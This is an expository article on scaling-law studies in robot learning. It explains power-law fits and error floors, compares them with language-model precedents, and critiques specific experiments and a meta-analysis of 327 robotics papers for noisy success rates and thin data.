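# Scaling-law studies of robot learning and what they show

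## What a scaling law is and how one is measured on robots

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a machine-learning model's error to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), or to the amount of data or computing power used to train it. To find one, researchers train a series of models at different scales, measure the error of each and fit a curve to the results. If the curve holds beyond the measured points, they can use it to predict how much ten times the data would reduce the error, and judge whether that is worth the money. Language-model researchers adopted the method around 2020, and robotics researchers followed later. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, found only four earlier papers that mentioned scaling laws for robots and similar systems, all from 2024.

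### Policies, demonstrations and pretraining

The models in question are policies, which take in camera images and other sensor readings and output robot actions, such as target positions for the joints of an arm. Policies for handling objects are mostly trained by imitation learning. People record demonstrations of a task, by steering a robot or by doing the task themselves with a hand-held gripper, and the model learns to copy them. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a dataset that pairs each state with the action the expert took in it, and a training process that reduces the average gap between the model's actions and the expert's. This process doesn't check whether the robot completes the task, such as getting water into a mug.

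A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers usually build it on a vision-language model already trained on large collections of images and text, so it doesn't have to learn what a mug is from robot data alone. They then typically pretrain it on broad data, often from many kinds of robot, and post-train it on a smaller dataset for one robot or task. A scaling study can vary the amount of pretraining data to test whether broad experience helps, or the amount of post-training data to test how many demonstrations a new task needs.

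### The power law and its floor

The usual formula is a power law:

error = A · X^(−a)

Here X is the amount of the resource, A is a constant that sets the overall level, and a is a positive number. The exponent is −a, so a larger a means a faster fall. (Papers differ on whether they print the minus sign.) Multiplying X by a given factor always shrinks the error by the same proportion, at the tenth demonstration or the ten-thousandth. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

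log(error) = log(A) − a · log(X)

which is a straight line with slope −a. That is why these studies plot their results on logarithmic axes, where each gridline stands for ten times the last.

The exponent a determines how much more of a resource is needed to reduce the error. Halving the error requires multiplying the resource by k = 2^(1/a), since k^(−a) must equal 1/2, whatever the value of the constant A. This factor is 4 at a = 0.5, 16 at a = 0.25, and 1,024 at a = 0.1. A laboratory with 1,000 demonstrations and a policy that fails 20% of the time would need 4,000 demonstrations to reach 10% if a = 0.5, and about a million if a = 0.1.

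Some error may never go away, however much of the resource the developers add. A camera may not show the contact that matters, or the model may be too small. A second version of the formula allows for this with an error floor, E:

error = E + A · X^(−a)

With a floor, only the part of the error above E follows a straight line on logarithmic axes. The raw error bends and levels off as it nears E. The floor also increases the data needed for a given improvement. If a policy fails 30% of the time and the floor is 10%, halving the failure rate to 15% means cutting the part above the floor from 20 points to 5. That is a factor of four, which at a = 0.5 takes 16 times the data, compared with 4 times if there were no floor. No amount of data would bring the failure rate below 10%.

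Estimating an error floor takes more data points than robot studies usually have. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that some error was irreducible but left out the floor because they had six points per curve and judged a third parameter statistically unjustified. That decision is reasonable, but any extrapolation from their formula assumes that failures will keep falling towards zero. Sartor and Thompson include an offset in their fits, so their exponents have a slightly different meaning, describing only the error above the floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, since the slope can change from one range of scale to another.

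### The language-model precedent

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They measured cross-entropy loss, which is high when a model gives little probability to the token that comes next. The loss followed power laws with exponents of −0.076 for parameters, −0.095 for data and −0.050 for computing power. These slopes are shallow, and doubling the parameters cut the loss by only about 5%. The result was useful because the trends were regular over a long range, in some cases more than seven orders of magnitude.

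Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor and separate terms for parameters (N) and tokens (D):

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

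"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion as the computing budget grows. To test this, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same computing budget as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

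Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups studied the same kind of model with the same kind of loss but got very different exponents. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, compare a computing-power exponent of −0.057 from Kaplan's work with −0.155 to −0.178 from Hoffmann's. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) attributes part of the gap to the fact that Hoffmann's exponent applies only to the loss above the floor, while Kaplan's applies to the total loss. Another part arises because Kaplan and colleagues left some parameters out of their count. Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, came close to Kaplan's rule for model size by copying his group's batch size, learning-rate schedule and way of counting parameters.

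The formula is still unsettled. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a form that couples the two terms, and at the largest training scales its recommended ratio of tokens to parameters differs from Chinchilla's by a factor of 100. Curves that agree within the range of the data can diverge far outside it, and robot studies have far fewer data points to fit than language-model studies do.

### What a study can vary, and what it can measure

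Roboticists can scale more quantities than the three obvious ones in language-model research: demonstrations, hours of recording, environments, objects, tasks, embodiments (the physical forms of the robots), parameters and computing power. Several of these increase together unless researchers vary them separately. If a team records 100 demonstrations in every kitchen, going from one kitchen to 32 also multiplies the demonstrations by 32, so a curve plotted against the number of kitchens mixes the effect of variety with the effect of data volume.

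On the other axis, the easiest measure to obtain is validation loss, the prediction error on recorded data kept out of training, because it needs no robot. But its meaning depends on how the policy works. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared four policies on a low-cost arm. For one of them, ACT, the loss directly compares predicted and demonstrated actions. Diffusion Policy produces actions by removing noise from a corrupted action sequence, and its loss measures how well the network identifies the noise, so the two losses are not on a common scale.

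People care about the success rate, the share of rollouts (trials in which the policy controls the robot by itself) that complete the task. It is slow to measure, since each rollout takes minutes of attention and a manual reset, and it is coarse, since a near miss counts the same as no movement at all. Lin and colleagues therefore used a graded score. In their pouring task, a tester gave up to three points each for grasping the bottle, pouring into the mug and placing the bottle on a coaster, then divided the total by nine. A rollout counted as a success only if it earned all three points for pouring. A rollout with a perfect grasp, the bottle's mouth just over the rim of the mug and a perfect placement would score 8 out of 9 but still count as a failure.

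The exponent for one of these measures is a poor guide to the exponent for another. Mean squared error is the square of root-mean-square error, so if the latter falls with a = 0.25, the former falls with a = 0.5, even though the robot behaves the same. Success rates pose a harder problem because a long task has many chances for error. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a sequence of 50 independent steps that each succeed 98% of the time, which succeeds as a whole only about 36% of the time.

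Suppose now that the error per step follows a power law in demonstrations with a = 0.5, so that four times the data halves it. As the error per step falls from 10% to 5%, the failure rate for the whole task falls from 99.5% to 92%, which looks like a = 0.05 on logarithmic axes. As the error per step falls from 2% to 1%, the failure rate falls from 64% to 39%, which looks like a = 0.34. The slope approaches 0.5 only when mistakes become rare. The failure rate therefore has no fixed exponent, even though the error per step does. A shallow slope in the failure rate could mean that data help little, or that the task is long and the policy is still bad at it.

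### Assumptions that robot data strain

Hoffmann and colleagues' method of dividing a budget between parameters and data assumes that every unit of data is equally informative, that computing power is the only expense, and that lower loss means a better model. The Shanghai monograph argues that all three assumptions hold less well for physical data.

Robot recordings are highly repetitive. Cowling's validation set holds 13,372 video frames, but they come from only 25 demonstrations of one arm picking up one ball. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and demonstrations from the same table share lighting, camera position and the operator's habits. The monograph compares much of a robot dataset to repeated text, and in language modelling, returns drop quickly after about four passes over the same text. The number of hours or frames can therefore grow tenfold while the information grows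 far less.

The cost assumption is more clearly wrong for robots. Hoffmann and colleagues minimised loss for a fixed number of arithmetic operations, roughly six per parameter per token, and did not count the effort of obtaining the text. Robot demonstrations take a lot of work to collect. For DROID, a public dataset of robot-arm recordings, 50 people at 13 institutions took a year to gather 76,000 trajectories. A laboratory that has to collect its own demonstrations may do better with a larger model and less data than a compute-only formula would recommend.

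A language model's validation loss measures the task it was trained to do, on text that other people wrote. A robot policy's validation loss is measured on recorded demonstrations, but when the policy runs, its own actions determine the situations it faces. A small mistake can put the gripper somewhere no demonstrator ever put it, which makes the next action worse, and the errors compound. The monograph cites a bound that Ross and Bagnell derived in 2010. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε per step on the expert's own states, the amount by which it falls short of the expert over T steps can grow as T²ε, compared with Tε if errors did not compound. The growth is quadratic because one early error can spoil every later step. Recorded data also leave out some failures. Cowling's most common failure was an arm that never left its rest position, which a validation set of demonstrations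 cannot contain because the demonstrator always moved. Validation loss can be a very poor guide to success. On one task in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), the policy with the lowest validation loss succeeded 2.7% of the time, while the best policy succeeded 80.7% of the time.

### How much forty rollouts can tell

All this would argue for measuring success on the robot and nothing else, were it not for the noise. Suppose a policy succeeds in 36 of 40 independent rollouts. The observed rate is 90%, but a somewhat better or worse policy could easily have produced the same count. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates. For an observed rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

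[ p + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p(1−p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

With p = 0.9 and n = 40, this comes to about 77% to 96%. However, the scaling law is fitted to the failure rate, which could be anywhere from 4% to 23%. The uncertainty seems modest for the success rate, but it is nearly sixfold for the failure rate, and that full ratio is visible when the failure rate is plotted on logarithmic axes.

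A small number of rollouts can leave the exponent uncertain. Suppose a policy trained in one environment fails 80% of the time, and one trained in 32 environments fails in 4 of 40 rollouts. The slope between those two points gives an exponent a of 0.6. If the second policy's true failure rate is 23%, a is 0.36, and if it is 4%, a is 0.86. Halving the error would take about seven times as many environments in the first case and a little over twice as many in the second. Fitting a line through several points averages out some of this noise, but the points with the fewest failures matter most for forecasts and are also the noisiest on a logarithmic scale. A policy that succeeds in all 40 rollouts cannot be plotted because zero has no logarithm.

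Running more trials reduces the uncertainty slowly. After 90 successes in 100 trials, the true failure rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. According to a separate survey also titled *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing a policy with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% rate takes about 356 independent trials of each, for the conventional 80% chance of detecting the difference. Graded scores help somewhat, because partial-credit scores between 0 and 1 never vary more than pass-or-fail scores with the same average.

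The trials are also not fully independent. Lin and colleagues tested each policy on new objects in 40 trials, five on each of eight objects, and a policy that cannot grip one odd-shaped bottle will probably fail all five trials with it. Results also vary between training runs. Cowling trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, four times on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the random seed, and the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten rollouts. A Wilson interval for any one of these models would describe that model's success rate but not the variation between the four.

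## Controlled experiments on the quantity and diversity of data

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues tried to separate the effects of variety and volume in the training data, using over 40,000 human demonstrations and over 15,000 rollouts on a real arm. They wanted policies that could do a single task in any room and with any object of the right kind, without further training.

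### Varying rooms, objects and demonstrations separately

The demonstrators used UMI, a hand-held gripper that a person can carry from room to room without a robot. Software reconstructs the gripper's path from its camera images, but this fails in dark rooms or in front of blank walls. About 90% of the recordings were usable. Large moving objects also disrupt the reconstruction, so Lin and colleagues avoided tasks such as opening drawers.

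The main experiments used two tasks. One was the pouring task, with the cap left on the bottle during tests. The other was picking up a computer mouse and placing it on a mouse pad facing forward, which sometimes required nudging it straight first. For each task, the researchers recorded demonstrations with 32 objects in one environment, one object in 32 environments, and a different object in each of 32 environments. They collected 120 demonstrations per object, environment or object-environment pair. They then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 objects, environments or pairs, using between 1/32 and all of the demonstrations.

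Every test used objects or environments that were absent from the training data. In each new environment, the tester put the object in a starting position and ran all 21 policies from it in shuffled order, without knowing which was which, then repeated the process from a new position. This gave the policies equal conditions and kept the tester's expectations from influencing the scores. But there was only one policy per combination, so the results don't show how much a score would have changed with a second training run or a different choice of eight rooms.

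### The power-law fits

Lin and colleagues defined the error as one minus the average score and fitted the power law error = A · X^(−a) to the results of the policies trained on all the demonstrations. The correlation r measures how close the points lie to a straight line on logarithmic axes, where −1 is a perfect fit.

| Task | What increased (X) | A | Exponent (−a) | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring | Objects | 0.825 | −0.703 | −0.987 |
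| Pouring | Environments | 1.180 | −0.844 | −0.960 |
| Pouring | Environment-object pairs | 1.068 | −0.579 | −0.980 |
| Mouse | Objects | 0.826 | −0.697 | −0.991 |
| Mouse | Environments | 0.827 | −0.466 | −0.966 |
| Mouse | Environment-object pairs | 1.263 | −0.683 | −0.942 |

With these exponents, halving the error takes between 2.3 and 4.4 times as many objects or environments. Generalizing to new objects was easier than generalizing to new environments. Eight training objects gave a score of about 0.8 on both tasks, while eight training environments gave 0.69 for pouring and 0.60 for the mouse task.

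The correlations are high, but they are weak evidence for a power law in particular. Each line is fitted to six points with no error floor, and many steadily falling curves would look fairly straight over so few points. Three of the lines also have A above 1, so for one environment or pair they predict a larger error than the scoring system allows.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. Lin and colleagues predicted that the mouse task would need 1,191 environment-object pairs to reach a score of 0.99, and left the prediction for future work to check. They based it on scores of 0.13, 0.15, 0.39, 0.56, 0.79 and 0.92 for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pairs. Under the fitted power law, each doubling should remove 38% of the error, but the first removed 2% and the last removed 62%. An exponential curve, in which each added pair removes the same share of the remaining error, fits this series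 better (r = −0.99) and reaches 0.99 at about 57 pairs. The power law fits better in four of the six series, so this one result doesn't refute it in general. But I would not plan a data collection around either number, because if the error levelled off at 1%, no number of pairs would be enough.

*Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) compared curve shapes directly, on policies given a box around the object to handle. A power law again gave a correlation of about −0.99, but the 95% confidence interval for the exponent on one task ran from −0.99 to −0.53, so halving the error could take 2 to 3.7 times as many objects. The points also curved away from the straight line as scores neared their maximum.

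### Where extra demonstrations stop helping

All six fits combine the effects of diversity and quantity, because every added environment or object came with 120 more demonstrations. The raw scores separate the two effects more clearly. With the total held at about 450 demonstrations, increasing the number of environment-object pairs from 4 to 32 raised the mouse score from 0.39 to 0.85. Using eight times as many demonstrations with the same 32 pairs raised it only to 0.92. The contrast is much weaker for pouring, where eight times as many pairs raised the score from 0.59 to 0.77 and eight times as many demonstrations then raised it to 0.88. Each step removed a little under half of the remaining error.

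Adding demonstrations appears to help little once each environment has a few dozen. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues fixed the training data at 16 environments and 64 objects and increased the number of demonstrations from 64 to 6,400. The pouring score rose from 0.48 to 0.78 by 400 demonstrations and was 0.73 at 6,400. The mouse score rose from 0.29 to 0.66 by 800 and was 0.63 at 6,400. With 8, 16 and 32 environment-object pairs, scores levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. The variety of the training data seems to limit how far more demonstrations can reduce error.

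Lin and colleagues recommend collecting data in as many environments as possible, with one object and 50 demonstrations in each. Extra objects per environment helped when there were few environments, but with 16 environments, four objects in each did no better than one. They tested this approach on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data for both tasks in one afternoon, using 32 environment-object pairs per task. In eight new environments, the towel policy succeeded in 87.5% of rollouts and the charger policy in 90%, though the towel policy succeeded in only three of five rollouts in two of the environments. These results are good evidence for the approach, but they don't test the power law, because each new task had only one training-set size.

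They also varied model size, but only on the pouring task. Enlarging the visual encoder, the part that processes camera images, raised the score from 0.66 to 0.81 and then 0.90. Enlarging the network that generates actions did not help, with scores of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.83 from smallest to largest. The encoder's earlier training on images was essential, as an encoder of the same size trained from scratch scored 0.03.

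### Which kinds of diversity help

Lin and colleagues summarised their results as "diversity is all you need", but they varied only rooms and objects. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the diversity of tasks, robots and demonstrators. They pretrained a policy called GO-1 on AgiBot World, a dataset of over a million demonstrations from one model of two-armed robot, then fine-tuned it on four test tasks.

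One experiment on task diversity compared three pretraining sets, each a tenth of the full data. A sample from a limited set of scenes led to an average score of 0.33, and a sample of the tasks most relevant to the tests led to 0.36. A random sample from every task led to 0.46, even though it contained fewer episodes with the skills that the tests required.

More data still helped when the tasks stayed diverse. The score was 0.28 without pretraining, 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 with 250,000 and 0.58 with a million. Shi and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponent of −0.08 and a correlation of −0.99, but the fit has only four points. One of them is the policy without pretraining, which they plotted at the amount of fine-tuning data because zero can't appear on a logarithmic axis. The other three points alone give an exponent of about −0.10. With that exponent, halving the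 error would take about 1,000 times as much data, rather than nearly 6,000 times. The scores therefore can't support a forecast far beyond a million demonstrations.

Variety among robots mattered less than many roboticists had assumed. Shi and colleagues compared two copies of another policy, RDT, one pretrained on AgiBot World and the other on Open X-Embodiment, a pooled dataset from 22 kinds of robot. After fine-tuning on a robot absent from AgiBot World, the AgiBot copy averaged 0.43 across five real-world tasks, and the other copy averaged 0.38. The two datasets also differ in quality and consistency, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having many robots, but it does show that a policy pretrained on only one robot can adapt well to a new one.

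Results differ when a policy is not fine-tuned on the new robot body. In simulated walking, *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) found that training on more robot bodies improved performance on unseen bodies, while more data from a fixed set of bodies gave diminishing returns. *OmniAct* (2026) also found that training on more bodies improved performance on unseen simulated ones. These findings are compatible with the fine-tuning results because fine-tuning gives a policy direct experience of the new body.

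Differences between demonstrators can make a policy worse. Two people may move a gripper along the same path at different speeds, which gives the policy conflicting targets for the same camera image. When Shi and colleagues adjusted the recordings to a predicted typical speed, the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, about the same gain as from using 2.5 times as much pretraining data. Too much variety in the shape of the path can also lower success. In *Geometric Entropy*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on increasingly varied paths to the same target, and success rose at first and then fell. On easier real tasks, and for a pretrained VLA, more variety only lowered success.

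### The cost of precision

A factory robot may see the same parts every day but need to place them within a fraction of a millimetre. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how many demonstrations precision requires, using three simulated tasks and over 100 training runs. In one task, an arm inserts a peg into a hole, and the tolerance P is the clearance between them, varied from 10 mm to 4 mm.

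At each tolerance the failure rate roughly followed a power law in the number of demonstrations, but the exponent depended heavily on the tolerance. For the peg it was −0.72 at 10 mm and −0.19 at 4 mm. Halving the failures would take 2.6 times the data in the easier case and 38 times in the harder one. To relate tolerance to data, Xu and colleagues fixed a target success rate and fitted

log N = m/(P − c) + n

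where N is the number of demonstrations, m and n are constants, and c is the tightest tolerance the system can approach. As P falls towards c, the denominator shrinks towards zero, so log N grows without bound and N grows faster still. Each time the distance P − c halves, the term m/(P − c) doubles, which squares the factor it contributes to N.

For the peg, c was 2.35 mm. At a 90% success rate, m was 28.62 and n was 7.42, and the logarithms appear to be base 2. With these values, the formula gives about 2,300 demonstrations at 10 mm and about 300,000 at 5 mm. The second figure is far beyond the experiment's training sets, which had roughly 200 to 2,000 demonstrations. Xu and colleagues obtained many of the values of N by extending their power laws, then fitted the precision formula to those values, so the close fit partly reflects the smoothness of those power laws.

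The value of c depends on the whole system, which may be the more useful finding. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised c to 3.85 mm. Replacing the cautious scripted demonstrator with one that inserted the peg in a single direct movement lowered it to 1.27 mm. The direct demonstrator failed about half the time at 5 mm, but the researchers kept only its successes, which were easier to imitate.

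### Validation error and success on a real robot

Lin and colleagues also checked whether validation error could replace rollouts as a measure of performance, and found it unreliable. On pouring, a fine-tuning method that needs less compute had lower error on recorded actions than full fine-tuning (0.0049 against 0.006) but scored lower on the robot (0.72 against 0.90).

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5 to put a green ball in a basket with a low-cost arm and ignore two red ones, using 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations. ACT, which had no robot pretraining, went from 1 success in 40 rollouts with 12 demonstrations to 37 in 40 with 100. The pretrained π0.5 started much higher, at 16 in 40, but levelled off near 70%. The number of training steps was the same throughout, so a policy with 200 demonstrations trained on each one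 about 17 times less often than a policy with 12. A flat curve could therefore reflect too little training rather than a limit to the benefit of more data.

The follow-up study compared 82 trained checkpoints with 930 of the rollouts. To put the policies on a more comparable scale, Cowling measured action error, the average difference between a policy's actions and the demonstrator's in held-out recordings. Within each policy, checkpoints with lower error tended to succeed more often, but action error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. For ACT, the rank correlation was −0.88, and the number of demonstrations alone would have produced about −0.89. Among checkpoints trained on the same number of demonstrations, action error did not reliably predict which would do better.

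Across policies at 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success was +0.90, so policies with lower error tended to do worse. Diffusion Policy trained on the original recordings had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. In most rollouts, its arm never moved. The recordings began with a pause before the demonstrator acted. After Cowling cut that pause from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 5% to 49%.

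Part of the inverted ranking comes from how error was measured. Errors grow as a policy predicts further ahead, and Cowling scored ACT over 100 steps but Diffusion Policy over 24. The study also covers one task on one arm, with about ten rollouts for most checkpoints. SmolVLA and π0.5 offer a fairer comparison because both had a horizon of 50 steps. At 200 demonstrations their errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), yet SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. Nearly all of the difference came from rollouts in which SmolVLA never started. Once the arm had moved, the success rates were 71% for SmolVLA and 73% for π0.5, and across SmolVLA's checkpoints lower action error predicted success well (correlation −0.81).

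## The meta-analysis of 327 robotics papers

Lin and colleagues measured their exponents with one gripper design and two main tasks. Sartor and Thompson looked for a pattern across the field in other researchers' published results. The first version of their paper, from May 2024, covered 198 papers, and the revision covers 327. Few of those papers were designed to study scaling, but some reported results for the same model trained on several amounts of data or at several sizes. Pooling these results gave Sartor and Thompson a wider range of robots and tasks than one laboratory could test.

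### From success rates to exponents

Sartor and Thompson collected success rates because they wanted to measure outcomes. A success rate can also be zero, so it can show when a model gains an ability that smaller versions lacked. They defined error as 100% minus the success rate and found 214 series of at least three points in which one resource increased. They fitted a power law with an error floor to each series, then took the mean and median of the exponents.

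| Resource | Series in the average | Mean exponent | Median exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | about 130 | −0.276 | −0.217 |
| Model size | 34 | −0.246 | −0.172 |
| Computing power | 24 | −0.141 | −0.105 |

On average, extra data improved performance more on seen tasks than on unseen ones, with mean exponents of −0.389 and −0.155 respectively. Sartor and Thompson took this gap as a sign that robots need diverse data. All of the seen series and all but one of the unseen series come from *CLIPort* (2021), which tested a policy that follows written instructions on a simulated tabletop. In *CLIPort*, "unseen" means new colours, shapes or objects in a kind of task that the policy had been trained on.

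One CLIPort task was to put blocks of a given colour in bowls. With familiar colours, a policy trained on ten tasks scored 54 out of 100 after one demonstration per task and 100 after 1,000. With new colours, it scored 32 after one demonstration, 55 after 100 and 46 after 1,000. A version trained on those colours in other tasks scored 76. This is good evidence that diverse training data helps, but it comes from a single benchmark. Several of the series that Sartor and Thompson counted as unseen match the scores of that last version, so their seen and unseen groups are less distinct than the labels suggest.

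The best success rates averaged 67%. Some series started at zero and rose only at larger scale, which Sartor and Thompson called emergent capabilities. They saw this in robot policies as data grew and in language models used to control robots as the models grew, but found no pattern in which abilities appeared. However, a score of zero is weak evidence that an ability is absent. The survey *Physical AI* calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83.2%. By the same arithmetic, a policy with no successes in 20 trials could have a true rate of almost 17%. On long tasks, the success rate can also stay near zero while each step steadily improves.

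### What "doubling performance" means

Sartor and Thompson calculate that "doubling performance" takes 24 times the data, 56 times the parameters or 736 times the computing power. These figures are 2^(1/a), where a is the median exponent for each resource, so they describe halving the error, for example from 33% to 16.5%, and not doubling the success rate, which would be impossible from 67%. The mean exponents would give 12, 17 and 136 times, respectively.

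The calculation also leaves out the error floor, even though every fit includes one. If the current error is e and the floor is E, halving the error requires multiplying the resource by

((e − E) / (e/2 − E))^(1/a)

This equals 2^(1/a) only when the error floor E is zero. If E is at least half the current error, no amount of the resource will halve the error.

Two of the CLIPort fits show how much the floor matters. In one task, the robot had to assemble kits of parts, and its error after 1,000 demonstrations was 48%. The fit has an exponent of −0.29 and a floor of 41%. The formula without a floor implies that 11 times the data would halve the error, but the full fit predicts a drop only to about 44%.

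In another task, the robot packed groups of household objects, and the error after 1,000 demonstrations was 6%. The exponent was −0.23, so under the formula without a floor, halving the error takes 20 times as many demonstrations. With the fitted floor of −5.4%, it takes just under 4 times as many. This second curve reaches zero error at about 30,000 demonstrations and then gives a success rate above 100%.

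Negative floors appear in about 70% of the data fits, 21 of the 34 model-size fits and 23 of the 24 computing-power fits. In several CLIPort fits the floor is exactly −0.9 times the lowest error in the series, probably because the fitting program reached a preset limit. A negative floor is a sign that there were too few data points to determine the shape of the curve, and it doesn't measure the error that would remain however much data was added. It also changes the exponent, since the program fits both together.

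### How little three points can settle

Sartor and Thompson preferred a power law to a straight line partly because it had a higher R², the share of the variation in the results that a curve accounts for. But their power law has three adjustable numbers, while a straight line has two. Three are usually enough to fit three data points almost exactly, provided that the error falls and the improvement slows down, so the higher R² is weak evidence for the power law.

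Suppose a policy fails 60%, 40% and 30% of the time after 10, 100 and 1,000 demonstrations. A power law with a floor of 20% and an exponent of −0.30 fits those results perfectly. If the last failure rate had been 28%, the perfect fit would have a floor of 10% and an exponent of −0.22, and halving the error above the floor would take 23 times the data. If it had been 32%, the floor would be 27% and the exponent −0.40, and halving that error would take 6 times the data. R² is 1 for all three fits, and a difference of two percentage points is well within the noise of 100 rollouts.

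Filtering by R² can exaggerate the benefit of scale. In the first version of their paper, Sartor and Thompson also reported averages for only the series with an R² above 0.7. With this filter, the median exponent for model size went from −0.18 to −0.38, which means that halving the error takes a model about 6 times larger instead of about 45 times. A series in which scale makes little difference tends to have a low R², because most of its variation is noise, so the filter tends to remove the cases where scaling helped least.

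The main averages include only series with exponents between −1 and 0. This excludes some implausibly steep fits, but also any series in which the error rose with scale, so the averages can't show how often scaling fails. The tables list about 190 series, so roughly 25 of the 214 seem to have been left out. The papers themselves may also omit failures, since a team that trains a larger model and sees no gain has less reason to publish the comparison.

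A few papers also have a large influence. The exponents in the tables come from 27 of the 327 papers, and CLIPort supplies about a third of the data series. Just over half of the model-size series come from one paper on VIMA, a model that follows prompts made of text and images. Without that paper, the median exponent for model size would be −0.21, and the multiple would be 27 instead of 56. Series from one paper often share a robot, code and test tasks, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent experiments.

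The computing-power figure is the least informative. All 24 series come from *TAIL* (2023), which adapted a pretrained model of about 172 million parameters to simulated household tasks. The series cover six sets of tasks and four kinds of adapter (a small group of weights added to the model). Computing power increased only because training ran longer, up to 100 passes over the same 40 demonstrations per task. Multiplying those 100 passes by 736 would mean more than 70,000 passes. I would not use this figure to plan a computing budget, because a developer with 736 times the computing power would spend much of it on a larger model and new data.

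The median series spans only a tenfold range, so a typical series can't be used to check any of the three multiples, the smallest of which is 24. *RoboJEPA* (2026) provides an example of a proper check, using models that predict how a scene will change as a robot acts. It fitted four kinds of curve to results from models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then compared the forecasts with the measured errors of models with 4 billion and 8 billion. A power law with a fixed exponent had two to three times the forecasting error of a curve whose exponent changes with scale. Sartor and Thompson had no held-out models of this kind.

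### The comparison with language models

Sartor and Thompson also concluded that robot performance improves faster with scale than language performance does. They compared their exponents with those of Kaplan and colleagues, which run from −0.050 to −0.095. The first version of their paper mixes up Kaplan's exponents for data and model size, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. The robot exponents describe failure rates, which can't exceed 100%, while Kaplan's describe cross-entropy loss, which has no upper limit.

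Suppose ten times the data raises a robot's success rate from 5% to 10%. The failure rate falls by only about 5%, from 95% to 90%. The negative logarithm of the success rate, which is closer in form to cross-entropy, falls by 23%, so its slope is almost five times as steep. The ranking of robotics against language models therefore depends partly on the measure. Switching measures favours robotics in this example, so the example doesn't show that language models improve faster. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several such measures for language-model agents and found that the choice affected both the quality of the fit and the exponents.

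Kaplan's fits also lack an error floor. Hoffmann's include one, and their exponent for computing power, −0.155 to −0.178, is steeper than both the robot mean (−0.141) and median (−0.105). At least for computing power, the claim that robotics scales faster than language depends on which language study one uses for comparison.

Language models' scores on tasks would be a fairer comparison for robot success rates, but those scores are also hard to forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho found predictable scaling in only 39% of the cases they examined in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Small changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

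### Published criticism and the authors' own caveats

The Shanghai monograph *Physical AI* criticises meta-analyses for averaging over very different tasks and measures, and treats studies that vary one factor at a time as clearer evidence. It also notes that success rates are noisy, and concludes that robotics has no established universal exponents yet.

Experiments on individual tasks also suggest that an average exponent over many tasks may be a poor forecast for any one of them. Xu and colleagues used a single learning algorithm, but their exponent for stacking blocks ranged from −0.06 to −0.26 as they made the blocks wider and easier to balance. The exponent for rolling a ball to a target ranged from −0.07 to −0.50 as the target grew. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* also found that the coefficients depend heavily on the task and the model's design.

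*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling, most of them outside robotics. Of these, 45 used a power law, but most left out details needed to reproduce the result. The paper also showed that changing the fitting procedure can change a study's conclusions.

Sartor and Thompson acknowledged several of these limits. They wrote that most series have too few points for a precise fit, and that differences between tasks cause large deviations even for the same model. They did not separate model architectures or assume that data, parameters and computing power grow in a fixed proportion. They asked roboticists to agree on common benchmarks and a standard definition of success so that future results would be easier to compare.

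## Large pretraining studies

Companies and large collaborations now pretrain robot models on thousands to a million hours of recordings. This lets them vary the amount of data over a much wider range than the tenfold span of a typical series in Sartor and Thompson's collection. But each training run is expensive, so their curves usually have only four or five points, and the earliest large study had no curve.

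### Pooling data from many robots

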